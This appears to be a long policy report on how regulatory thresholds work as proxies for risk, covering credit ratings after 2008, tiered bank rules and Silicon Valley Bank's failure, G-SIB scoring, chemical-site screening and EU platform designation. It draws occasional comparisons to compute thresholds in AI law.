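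Setting different thresholds helps most when the shared proxy is only slightly wrong. It gave little protection with credit ratings because the ratings fell so far. Most holders could have kept a security that slipped from AAA to A, but a fall from AAA to BB crossed nearly every threshold.

The rules were only one reason for the sales. Financial firms had borrowed heavily for short periods, often overnight, using mortgage securities as collateral. Romano, drawing on the economist Gary Gorton, explains that lenders accepted AAA collateral without investigating it, much as depositors trust an insured bank. When mortgage defaults rose, lenders could not tell which borrowers were in trouble and stopped renewing the loans, so the borrowers had to sell. Banks' own risk models also led many of them to sell the same assets at the same time.

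### What the rules caused

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* attributes the inaccurate ratings to the agencies' competition for market share, pressure from investment banks for high grades, poor models, and too few staff to rate new securities and monitor old ones. It also cites federal rules that encouraged investors and banks to seek top ratings, and agencies to provide them. Without those rules, issuers would still have paid the agencies, and the models would still have underestimated a nationwide fall in house prices. Investors with no legal need for ratings also relied on them.

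The rules increased demand for the grade and weakened buyers' interest in whether it was accurate. Subprime securities paid more than safer ones with the same grade but required no more capital, so a bank that wanted the highest return on its capital had a reason to choose the riskiest securities within each grade.

Romano's best evidence that capital rules mattered is that banks held more mortgage securities on average than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, and concentrated more of their holdings in them. She infers that investors without the Basel incentives did not find these securities attractive. However, insurers and pension funds also had rules based on ratings, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of the low capital charge for mortgages than of ratings in general. Banks also held some of the securities because they were preparing to sell them.

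Other parts of the capital rules encouraged leverage without depending on ratings. Under the first Basel Accord, a bank could move mortgages into a separate company, guarantee that company's short-term debt, and hold less than a fifth of the capital it would have needed to keep the mortgages itself.

Mortgages also became riskier over time. When regulators gave them a low risk weight in the 1980s, most mortgages went to borrowers with good credit. By the mid-2000s, many went to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising and they could refinance. The risk weight stayed the same, and the rating agencies gave securities backed by the new loans the same grades as those backed by the old ones.

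White (2010), in *Markets*, describes how regulation had put three rating agencies at the centre of the bond market, so that any mistakes they made would have serious consequences. Conflicts of interest and bad models explain most of the error in the ratings, while regulation and short-term borrowing help explain why it did so much damage.

### What replaced ratings after section 939A

Congress tried to end this reliance in 2010. According to UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*, Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to review its regulations, remove references to credit ratings and substitute its own standard of creditworthiness. Congress did not say what that standard should be. Ratings were so widely used that even the tax authorities had to remove them from their regulations in 2011 (ThinkAdvisor,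 2011).

The table shows what replaced ratings in three federal rules and one set of state rules.

| Rule | Earlier role of ratings | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds that banks may hold | Minimum of BBB- | The bank judges that the risk of default is low and records its reasons |
| Money market funds | 97% of holdings in the top short-term grade | The fund's board decides that each holding presents minimal credit risk |
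| Regulation M, against price manipulation during securities offerings | Exemption for investment-grade bonds | Credit risk models |
| Insurers' capital for mortgage securities | Rating set the amount | Loss estimates from a firm the regulators hired |

State insurance regulators made the last of these changes in 2009, before section 939A, which did not apply to state regulators. They hired the asset manager PIMCO to estimate losses on each mortgage security. This reduced the capital insurers needed at a time when downgrades would otherwise have raised it sharply. Regulators may therefore abandon a shared proxy because it has become expensive for the firms they supervise, whether or not the replacement is better.

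Partnoy considers the bank regulators' reform the most successful. Banks may still consult ratings but must consider other evidence, such as the interest rate that investors demand on a bond. Two banks can now reach different conclusions about the same bond, which makes a shared error less likely. But banks may also buy their data and analysis from outside, and if most of them use the same supplier, they could again make the same errors.

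He judges the whole reform a failure. Section 939A covered regulations, so some statutes still required ratings, including the law on federal loans for highways. Agencies also added new references to ratings, such as a 2016 Federal Communications Commission rule that depended partly on whether a company was rated BBB- or better. The SEC did not replace ratings in Regulation M until June 2023, as its commissioner Lizarraga (2023) noted in a statement supporting the change.

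Many investors kept using ratings by choice. Partnoy found minimum ratings in the investment policies of states, cities, universities and pension funds. He also notes that Moody's shares rose about 355 per cent between the signing of the act and January 2017, compared with 112 per cent for the S&P 500. The share price is weak evidence that regulation still supported Moody's business, because companies also issued many bonds in those years. The investment policies are better evidence that people keep relying on a measure after the law stops requiring it.

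Ratings do not seem to have improved. Partnoy cites a 2015 study by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, which found that after the act the agencies gave lower ratings, issued more false warnings and made less informative downgrades. The three researchers suggested that tougher regulation of the agencies was responsible. Congress changed the agencies' legal liability and supervision in the same act, so the study cannot isolate the effect of removing ratings from the rules.

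### Why other countries kept them

Section 939A applied only to American federal agencies. The Basel standards still use ratings, and Partnoy reports that European financial institutions resisted efforts to remove them from European rules. Ratings persist partly because every substitute has its own problems. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) identifies the lack of a valid, universally accepted alternative as a major obstacle to replacing them, even in the United States.

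Market prices react faster than ratings but can fall in a panic. The second Basel Accord allowed the largest banks to assess credit risk with their own models, but Romano notes that this let them hold less capital than the standard weights required. Small banks may not be able to afford such models.

Barbara Ridpath, who once ran S&P's ratings business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, called regulators' dependence on credit ratings a "significant structural flaw", according to GlobalCapital's *Regulators ‘exacerbating dependence on ratings’*.

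In March 2026 American regulators proposed a risk weight of 65 per cent for loans to investment-grade companies, with each bank using its internal ratings to decide which companies qualify. Capital for a $1,000 loan would fall from $80 to $52 if the borrower qualified. Using internal ratings would remove the rating agency's conflict of interest but create another, because a bank would save money by grading its own borrowers generously.

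### Romano's case against uniform rules

Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that the Basel Accords made a regulatory error international. Banks in many countries had the same incentive to hold mortgage securities, so losses that might have stayed mostly in the United States spread abroad. If countries had given their banks different incentives, fewer banks would have made the same mistake. Goodhart and Wagner's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (2012) similarly criticised the third Basel Accord for ignoring how alike large banks had become.

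She does not claim that banks would have behaved completely differently without common rules. Managers often copy one another, because investors are less likely to blame someone whose rivals made the same loss. But common rules steered that copying toward particular assets. She also accepts that some uniform rules are safer. For example, a simple leverage limit compares capital with total assets without weighting them by risk, so it does not favour mortgages over other loans.

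The history only partly supports Romano. American regulators had adopted their ratings rule for mortgage securities separately from the international one, so copying would have spread the error even without a binding agreement. They could have required more capital than the Basel rules did, but they did not want to restrict lending to poorer home buyers. But American banks had a leverage limit as well as risk weights, and Romano cites the economist Ashoka Mody's view that European banks, which had no such limit, entered the crisis with more debt.

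*Extraterritorial Financial Regulation* gives the main reason for wanting common rules anyway. Every country benefits from a stable financial system but would like the others to pay for it. A country with lax rules can attract risky business while others bear much of the cost if that business fails. Countries that set their own rules would then compete to be lenient instead of running useful experiments.

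In *GSIB-Regulatory Capital Rule*, a letter to the Federal Reserve, Zaring (2026) uses recent experience to argue for uniform capital rules across countries. A 2023 American proposal would have raised banks' capital by 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in Europe and 3 per cent in Britain. The European Union and Britain then delayed parts of their own rules, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. Zaring argues that American banks could not compete fairly under the stricter rules and that a common standard improves the supervision of foreign banks.

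Romano's earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, offers a partial answer to the problem of lax rules. It proposed that other countries review any departure from Basel, monitor its effects and disallow it if it increased risk to the system. But the reviewers would need a good measure of that risk. Romano cites a survey that found 31 competing measures, and she argues that none would stay reliable for long. A common minimum with room for stricter rules seems more workable, although it would still leave every country exposed to errors in the minimum.

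### How far the comparison with compute holds

A credit rating is an opinion that an agency sells to the company it is grading, and the agency can relax its standards to win business. Training compute is a physical quantity, so two honest people who count it the same way should reach similar totals. But AI developers report their own totals, and they may soon choose and pay the auditors who check those totals, which would create some of the same conflict of interest that affected ratings.

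Issuers also changed the product itself, and a compute threshold looks more vulnerable to this tactic. They divided pools of mortgages into tranches, which left the total risk unchanged but moved most of the claims into the top grade. Distillation can similarly lower a model's compute total without removing much of its ability.

Manipulating a measure becomes more profitable as more rules use it, whether the firm wants a higher grade, as bond issuers did, or a lower total, as an AI developer might. Suppose a firm can restructure a product for $3 million so that it falls on the favourable side of a threshold, and that this is worth $1 million to the firm under each rule that uses the threshold. The firm would lose money if only one or two rules used the threshold, but it would gain $1 million if four did, because it pays the cost once and benefits under every rule.

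The sudden collapse of 2007 and 2008 is a weaker parallel. A model's training compute does not change after training, so thousands of existing models could not suddenly cross a compute threshold. AI laws also have nothing like the cycle in which forced sales push down prices and cause more forced sales. If compute fails as a proxy, the likelier result is that a dangerous model escapes several duties without anyone noticing.

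A measure is also much easier to replace early. When Congress ordered regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, regulators had been using them there for more than 70 years, and investors had written them into their own policies. American law first used the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, and few contracts or investment policies are likely to depend on it yet.

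## Bank rules split into tiers, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, any American bank with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet a set of new, stricter standards from the Federal Reserve (the Fed). In 2018 and 2019, Congress and the Fed replaced that single threshold with several higher ones, each adding a few duties. Economists could then compare how banks behaved under the two systems. The same change loosened the rules for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023.

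### The $50 billion line

At $50 billion, on top of the duties that began at $10 billion, a bank had to:

- take part in the Fed's own annual stress test, and run its own twice a year
- submit a yearly plan showing that it would have enough capital in a recession
- keep enough cash and easily sold assets to meet heavy withdrawals, and test this every month
- write a plan for winding itself up if it failed.

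*The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate by Alvero and colleagues that a bank with just over $50 billion in assets spent about $4 million a year complying with Dodd-Frank. About $1 million of that came from duties that began at $50 billion, and the rest came from duties that began at $10 billion. Zywicki attributes the whole $4 million to the $50 billion threshold, which is about four times the estimated cost of the duties that began there.

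Zywicki's point about the number's origin is stronger, since Congress never clearly explained why it chose $50 billion. By 2018 the Senate Banking Committee was objecting that the threshold was not based on what a bank did. A regional bank that made ordinary mortgages and small-business loans could face the stricter standards while posing little threat to the financial system.

The older rules were not quite uniform. The main liquidity requirement, the liquidity coverage ratio, divides a bank's easily sold assets by the withdrawals it should expect in 30 days of stress. As bankregblog explains in *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, most banks above $50 billion in assets had to meet only 70 per cent of the full requirement. The full requirement applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, which later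 mattered for SVB.

### The four categories of 2019

The 2018 law raised the general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, but let the Fed apply stricter standards to banks with $100 billion or more. In October 2019 the Fed used that power to create four categories, with the strictest rules in Category I. Total assets decide the category for most banks, but four other measures can move a bank with at least $100 billion into a stricter one.

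| Category | Which banks | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| IV | $100 billion in assets | Fed stress test every two years; yearly capital plan; quarterly liquidity stress tests |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Fed stress test every year; own stress test every two years; a second leverage limit; tighter liquidity rules |
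| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Own stress test every year; full liquidity rules; paper gains and losses on some securities count towards capital |
| I | Global systemically important banks | Extra capital; stricter leverage limit; enough long-term debt to absorb losses |

Short-term wholesale funding is money that companies and investors can withdraw quickly. Off-balance-sheet exposure includes loans that a bank has promised but the customer has not yet drawn.

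A bank needs to pass only one of these thresholds to fall into a category. A bank with $150 billion in assets and $80 billion in cross-border activity is in Category II, although its assets are far below $700 billion. The 2022 chip rule, by contrast, covered only chips that exceeded both of its limits.

Adding a second threshold does not always bring more firms under a rule. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2018) suggested using several complementary thresholds to prevent avoidance, and cited a rule that covers banks whose trading assets and liabilities reach $1 billion or exceed 10 per cent of their total assets. At the end of 2017, all 30 firms covered by the rule had passed $1 billion. The percentage test may still have deterred some banks from avoiding the rule, but these figures don't show whether it did.

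### How banks responded to the new lines

In a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Siedlarek and Wang looked at whether banks still bunched below the lines. They used regulatory filings to get large banks' total assets for each quarter from 2016 to 2023. For each line, they plotted the distribution of bank sizes around it before and after the new categories took effect in 2020. A steep rise just below a line means that unusually many banks are that size.

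Before 2020, about 75 per cent of the observations of banks with assets between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. That share fell after the $50 billion threshold was removed, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often, relative to the number of banks with more than $10 billion.

By contrast, bunching increased below $100 billion. Banks with between $80 billion and $120 billion in assets had been spread fairly evenly across that range, but after 2020 many more of them had around $90 billion. Bunching also increased below $250 billion, though by less. Siedlarek and Wang could not test the $700 billion line because only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion.

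They suggest that banks avoid crossing the $100 billion threshold more than the $250 billion one because Fed stress tests and several liquidity rules first apply at $100 billion. At $250 billion, banks mostly have to do the same things more often or to a stricter standard. This fits the notch model, and it means that regulators who stagger their thresholds can still leave a large increase in requirements at the first one.

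Neither new threshold stopped banks from growing past it. Four banks crossed $100 billion before the change and five after it, while two crossed $250 billion before and four after. With so few banks, these differences could easily be due to chance. Pandemic deposits and inflation also made nearly every bank larger.

The study is good evidence that banks respond to whichever line is in force. It is weaker evidence that staggering duties reduces avoidance, because the reform also cut the total number of duties and freed banks between $50 billion and $100 billion from most of them. Simply abolishing the $50 billion line would have reduced bunching there by the same amount. As with the New York Fed's figures for the $10 billion line, repeated counts of a few banks that stayed near $90 billion could also explain much of the cluster. However, the 2018 law had already eased the rules for banks below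 $100 billion before the categories took effect, so the comparison may understate how much bunching the old line caused.

### How Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its rules

SVB served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. When investment boomed in 2020 and 2021, its customers deposited the money they had raised, and SVB put much of it into long-term government and mortgage securities. The table gives the bank's total assets. Most of the figures come from the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), and the 2019 figure comes from Fox Business' *Federal Reserve sounded alarm about Silicon Valley Bank's risk management in 2019*.

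| Date | Total assets | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | about $50 billion | Discussing the move to large-bank supervision |
| End of 2019 | about $70 billion | No longer near a line |
| End of 2020 | $113 billion | Above $100 billion, but its average was not |
| End of 2021 | $209 billion | In Category IV since June, with most duties still to come |
| March 2022 | $217 billion | First capital plan due in April |
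| End of 2022 | about $209 billion | First Fed stress test due in 2024 |

By the end of 2017, SVB's managers and its supervisors had started to discuss the bank's move to large-bank supervision. After the 2018 law, the bank no longer had to prepare for the stricter standards, and it made no plan to do so.

In July 2018 the Fed also raised the asset threshold for moving a bank to its large-bank supervisors from $50 billion to $100 billion, to match the new law. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure, this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40 per cent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while its assets more than doubled.

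Supervisors can notice a danger that no written rule covers, so they are a useful backup when the rules are wrong. When the Fed moved the thresholds for rules and supervision together, it weakened the backup along with the rules. This drawback of coupling would not show up in a list of legal duties.

SVB then grew faster than the new system could add requirements. A bank enters Category IV when its average assets over four quarters reach $100 billion, which keeps out banks that exceed that amount only briefly. SVB's average reached the threshold in June 2021, but each new requirement had its own grace period. By the time SVB had to submit its first capital plan, its assets were more than twice the threshold.

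Supervisors could have prepared SVB for the change, but some told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that senior officials did not want them to "pull forward" the rules for larger banks. They described a "cliff effect" when SVB crossed the threshold. The number of people supervising it rose from about 8 to 20, and the new team needed months to form its own view. The categories were meant to make requirements increase gradually as a bank grew, but a bank that doubles in size in a year still faces an abrupt change.

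### Rules that came later or not at all

The Federal Reserve's reviewers compared the rules that applied to SVB with those it would have faced without the changes of 2018 and 2019.

| Requirement | Under the older rules | What applied to SVB |
|---|---|---|
| Capital plan | From April 2019 | From April 2022 |
| Fed stress test | Every year from 2020 | Every two years from 2024 |
| Bank's own stress tests | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
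| Liquidity stress tests | Every month | Every quarter from July 2022 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full version | None; 70 per cent version due in October 2023 |
| Paper losses on some securities | Deducted from capital from 2021 | Not deducted |
| Second leverage limit | From 2021 | None |
| Holding company's plan for winding up | From July 2019 | None |

Under the earlier rules, the full liquidity requirement and the deduction of paper losses would have applied to SVB because it passed $10 billion in foreign exposure in 2020, not because it crossed the $50 billion line. It earned less than a tenth of its revenue from foreign clients. The 2019 rule replaced the $10 billion test with a $75 billion one for cross-border activity. SVB therefore escaped both requirements because the Fed raised this separate line, not because it split one line into several. The old test would have caught SVB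 for a reason that had little to do with its main weakness.

### Whether the older rules would have prevented the failure

SVB would have failed the full liquidity requirement. Its ratio was about 91 per cent in December 2022, a shortfall of roughly $8 billion, and about 83 per cent in February 2023, a shortfall of roughly $14 billion. It would have passed the 70 per cent version throughout its last year, so without its foreign exposure it would have met the liquidity requirement even under the older rules.

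An extra $14 billion would not have covered the withdrawals. Customers took out $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and asked for another $100 billion the next day. The requirement could have helped only by making the bank change its practices earlier, for example by holding more cash or attracting steadier deposits. Quarterly public reports of the ratio might have added pressure to make such changes, or might have started the run sooner.

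The capital rule looks less important. When interest rates rise, older securities that pay lower rates lose value. Deducting the paper losses on securities that SVB was prepared to sell would have cut its capital by $1.9 billion, from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, still well above the 7 per cent it needed. But SVB classified 78 per cent of its securities as ones it would hold until they matured, and neither the old nor the new rule deducted losses on those. By the third quarter of 2022, its total paper losses were 110 per cent of its capital.

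Stress tests might have helped more, but the Fed's severe scenarios in those years assumed a recession with low interest rates, and SVB was at risk from rising rates. Tests run by SVB itself would have had a better chance of exposing this risk, because the bank would have had to design scenarios for its own business.

The reviewers claimed only that the older requirements "may have" led SVB to hold more capital and liquid assets. They acknowledged that the bank could have kept its size or foreign exposure below the old thresholds. They had less than seven weeks and wrote with hindsight, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) notes. Their comparison shows which rules the changes removed or delayed, but it cannot show that SVB would have survived under those rules. The reviewers warned that separating causes is "quite difficult from a single event".

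### The dispute over the cause

Fed reviewers named four causes: bad management, supervisors who did not see how vulnerable SVB was, supervisors who acted too slowly on the problems they did see, and rule changes along with less assertive supervision.

The case against SVB's managers is the easiest to make. The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk since 2017. In 2022 its managers changed their model's assumptions to get back within those limits, and removed hedges that would have protected the bank from rising rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that risk management standards still applied to banks of SVB's size after 2018, yet the bank reportedly had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023.

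Supervisors had plenty of warning. In 2019 examiners wrote that SVB's funding was concentrated in venture capital and private equity firms with large, irregular cash flows, but they gave its liquidity the highest rating. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test. These failures broke a rule that did apply to SVB and should have led to an order for immediate action, but supervisors accepted that the shortfall was an "operational" matter. The inspector general's three findings all concern supervision. Supervisors did not act firmly on the rules they had, which is the best reason to doubt that more rules would have been enough.

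American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* blames SVB's failure on inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases, rather than on the 2018 reform that the reviewers blamed. Those increases explain why SVB failed when it did, but they hurt every bank with long-term securities, and few others failed.

The rule changes are also hard to separate from the weak supervision. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. The reform probably did as much harm by changing what supervisors thought their superiors wanted as by removing any single requirement.

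### Raising and indexing the lines

The 2019 thresholds are fixed in dollars, and inflation has since brought more banks near them. In *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*, Bautzer reported in June 2026 that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expected to move the thresholds soon, and that banks wanted them to rise automatically with the economy. Walker (2026) reported in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* that an update could ease the rules for six banks, including American Express and Deutsche Bank's American business. Williams (2026) described a Senate bill to index bank thresholds in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*.

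None of this had changed the four categories by the start of December. Bowman testified on December 1 that the Fed was developing a proposal to update the dollar thresholds in rules it controls alone and to index them every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. She argued that a bank can become subject to stricter rules as prices rise even if its relative size and risk stay the same.

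If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and the economy grows by 5 per cent a year in cash terms, a $100 billion threshold would reach $116 billion after five years if indexed to prices and $128 billion if indexed to the economy. Either index would correct for drift that affects all banks, but would not help with a bank like SVB, whose assets grew by 271 per cent in the three years to the end of 2021, compared with 29 per cent for the industry. A threshold that rose with the industry's assets would have reached $129 billion by then, so SVB would still have crossed it, but later.

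An automatic increase suits a dollar threshold because inflation raises the dollar value of a bank's assets without making the bank more dangerous. But better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, so copying automatic increases into AI law could move the threshold in the wrong direction.

### What size did not measure

Splitting the rules into tiers addressed problems with the $50 billion threshold. Banks had avoided growing past it, and a mortgage lender above it faced the same basic standards as a far more complex bank. But tiers could not make total assets a better guide to risk. The Kansas City Fed points out that small banks may be more likely to fail than large ones, although their failures usually do less damage.

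SVB was unusual in ways that its size did not reveal. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* compares it with other large banks at the end of 2022:

| | SVB | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits above the insurance limit | 94% | 41% |
| Securities as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 12% | 10% |

SVB looked safer than its peers on capital, the measure that bank rules rely on most. Its funding also looked steady, because supervisors of regional banks used a measure of "core" deposits that left out some unstable kinds of funding but counted SVB's large uninsured accounts.

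SVB's short-term wholesale funding, one of the extra measures in the 2019 categories, passed $50 billion in December 2022. That would have made the bank subject to the 70 per cent liquidity requirement from October 2023, but it failed seven months earlier, and it would have met the requirement anyway. None of the extra measures covered interest rate risk or rapid growth.

Regulators could add thresholds for both, and for uninsured deposits. That would probably catch the next bank that resembles SVB. But a bank that fails for another reason could still be in the lightest category, or below all of them, so supervisors would need to be free to act on problems they see before it crosses a threshold.

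## Scores, screening and designation: global banks, chemical sites and online platforms

Some regulators use a number to find possible cases and leave part of the decision to officials. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision does this for the world's largest banks. The American government did it for chemical sites that terrorists might attack, and the European Union does it for online platforms. Each system still has a threshold, but they differ in what officials can do about a dangerous case below it.

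### How the Basel Committee scores global banks

A few banks are so large and so closely tied to others that the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. Size alone is a poor guide to that damage, so the 2013 method in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* combined 12 indicators into one score. A bank would reach the maximum of 10,000 basis points only if it were the only one in the sample. A 2018 revision added trading volume as another indicator (Mondaq, 2018).

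The indicators form five groups, each making up a fifth of the score. For each indicator, the Committee calculates a bank's share of the sample's total. The table shows the scores of an invented bank. Its 2 per cent share of total exposures is 200 basis points, a fifth of which, 40 basis points, counts towards its score.

| Group | What it measures | Bank's average share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
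| Size | Total exposures | 2.0% | 40 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities issued | 2.4% | 48 |
| Substitutability | Payments; assets held for customers; underwriting and trading | 1.8% | 36 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale | 3.1% | 62 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities | 2.5% | 50 |
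| Total | | | 236 |

A bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital, set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The invented bank is in the second band. If it had €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need €6 billion of extra capital.

Because the score is a composite, it can miss a bank that matters in only one way. Suppose a bank holds 12 per cent of the customer assets held by the sample banks, but has a share of only 0.5 per cent in every other indicator. The customer-assets indicator has a weight of one-fifteenth, so it adds 80 points. The others add about 47, which brings the total to 127, just below the threshold. Yet if the bank failed, its customers might be unable to find another to hold their assets.

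According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page, supervisors can use their judgement to put a bank in a band even if its score is above or below the relevant threshold. The Committee also limits how much the substitutability group can add to a score, because a handful of banks dominate payments and custody.

The score has another weakness that judgement about individual banks does not fix. It measures each bank's share of a total, so if every bank doubled its derivatives, no score would change. A compute threshold set relative to the largest training run has the same drawback.

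### Banks that shrink in December

For most indicators, the Committee has used the value on the last day of the financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days, which regulators call window dressing.

Suppose the invented bank has 4.5 per cent of the sample's derivatives. If it cuts them by a quarter at the end of December, and the total for the sample hardly changes, its score falls by 7.5 points to 228.5. That puts it in the lowest band and reduces the capital it must hold by €2 billion, even if it rebuilds the whole position in January.

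The Committee's researchers found evidence of window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Banks made sizeable adjustments around the end of the year, particularly in derivatives, and window dressing accounted for about half of the observed contraction. The trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA, which represent firms that could face higher surcharges if the rule changed, replied that the evidence was not robust. Banks do have other reasons to shrink in December, when customers trade less, but these are compatible with the research, which attributes only about half of the contraction to window dressing.

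The practice distorts the measurement, and once a year it can also disrupt the financial system that the rule is meant to stabilize. When several of the largest banks cut back in the same week, other firms find it harder to borrow or trade.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end values. It considered averaging daily, month-end or quarter-end figures and preferred daily ones. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024) explains that daily averaging would remove the incentive for window dressing.

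The invented bank would gain less from a brief cut in its derivatives if its score used more frequent figures. If it made the cut for only the last two weeks of December, its score based on daily averages would still be 235.7, so it would stay in the second band. With quarter-end figures, one cut would lower the score only to about 234, but the bank could make the same cut four times a year and get back to 228.5. With daily figures, it would have to stay smaller for most of the year, which is the purpose of the rule. The drawback is that banks have to produce reliable figures every day for items they used to report once.

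Smaller steps would also help. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed setting the surcharge for American banks in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. Dropping one step would then save the invented bank €0.4 billion instead of €2 billion, so it would have less reason to rearrange its business.

### What the bank score costs and misses

The bank score takes effect slowly. When the Committee revised its method in 2018, it planned to use data from the end of 2020 for the 2021 assessment and to apply the resulting surcharges from January 2023. A bank that grows as fast as SVB did could double in size in those two years.

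The bank scoring is unusually open, however. With its 2025 results, the Basel Committee published the indicators for each bank in the sample, the totals it divided them by and the cut-off score, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Credit Suisse was in the lowest band when the Swiss authorities arranged for a rival, UBS, to rescue it in March 2023. Its score correctly reflected its importance, but the extra capital did not stop customers from leaving. That month, the American government protected all of SVB's depositors because it feared wider damage, although SVB was far too small and domestic to score near 130.

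### Screening chemical sites

The United States used a lower threshold and more individual assessment to protect chemical sites from terrorists. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, a site had to report to the Department of Homeland Security if it held more than a set quantity of any of over 300 listed chemicals. The quantity depended on the danger. For chlorine, it was 2,500 pounds for the risk of a toxic leak and 500 pounds for the risk of theft, since a thief needs much less to make a weapon.

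The report was a survey called a Top-Screen, due within 60 days of acquiring the chemical, according to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later ran the programme. Officials then decided whether the site was high-risk and, if it was, put it in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. The owner had to assess the site's weaknesses and write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*.

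By 2015 the department had collected data from about 37,000 sites and judged about 2,900 of them (8 per cent) high-risk. The rest had filled in a survey and had no further duties under the programme. Heim and Koessler wanted a compute threshold to serve as a similar first filter.

A chemical quantity is also a better proxy for danger than compute. A company that gets below the threshold by storing less chlorine makes its site less dangerous, although it may need more deliveries, which would move some of the risk onto the roads. Using a better algorithm to get below 10^26 operations does not make a model safer.

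### What auditors found

The closer look took a lot of staff and time. The department had about 240 posts for the programme in 2013, and Congress's auditors estimated that year that it would need another seven to nine years to review the security plans waiting for approval. The department's reviews sped up considerably after that. The auditors also found that its risk assessments concentrated on possible deaths and injuries and left out economic damage and each site's vulnerability. The department introduced a new assessment method in 2016.

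The auditors' 2015 findings were more worrying, because they concerned sites that officials had released. The department judged the danger of a toxic leak from the owner's calculation of how far a harmful cloud could spread. It did not check that figure for sites it had not classed as high-risk for such a leak. The auditors estimated that about 6,400 sites had reported this kind of hazard and that more than 2,700 of them, or 44 per cent, had got the distance wrong.

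If an owner overstated the distance, an official would probably review the case and could correct the error, but an owner who understated it might be screened out and never looked at again. A filter therefore needs some checks on the cases it screens out.

Some owners never reported. In April 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The company had told state officials that it stored about 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, far above the federal reporting threshold, but it had not filed a Top-Screen, and the federal government did not know about the site. The programme dealt with terrorism, so it might not have prevented the fire that set off the explosion.

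### When the programme's authority lapsed

The whole programme depended on a law that Congress had to renew. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate did not act in time. The law expired on July 28, and about 3,300 high-risk sites were no longer bound by the rules, according to the agency's announcement in *CFATS Expiration Notice* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2023).

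All the duties ended on the same day. The agency could no longer require security measures or inspect sites, which it had been doing about 160 times a month. It also could no longer check the names of people with access to dangerous chemicals against terrorist records, about 9,000 names a month according to figures relayed in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). At those rates, a year's lapse means roughly 1,900 missed inspections and 108,000 unchecked names.

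Sites also no longer had to report their chemicals, and the agency took the reporting system offline. The agency still knew which sites had been dangerous in July 2023, but it could not require new ones to identify themselves. Its list of dangerous sites would become less useful every month, even if Congress later restored the programme.

The duties failed together because they shared a legal authority, not because a threshold had drifted or anyone had gamed the rules. Giving each duty its own well-chosen threshold would not have removed that dependence. Separate expiry dates, or a reporting duty in permanent law, would have left the government with at least some information.

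### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms this large must, among other things, assess and reduce the risks they create, pay for independent audits, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, publish a record of their advertisements and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

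A platform takes on these duties only after the European Commission designates it. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets the Commission rely on the user count the company publishes or on any other information it has. The company then has four months to comply. Its designation ends only if the platform stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year.

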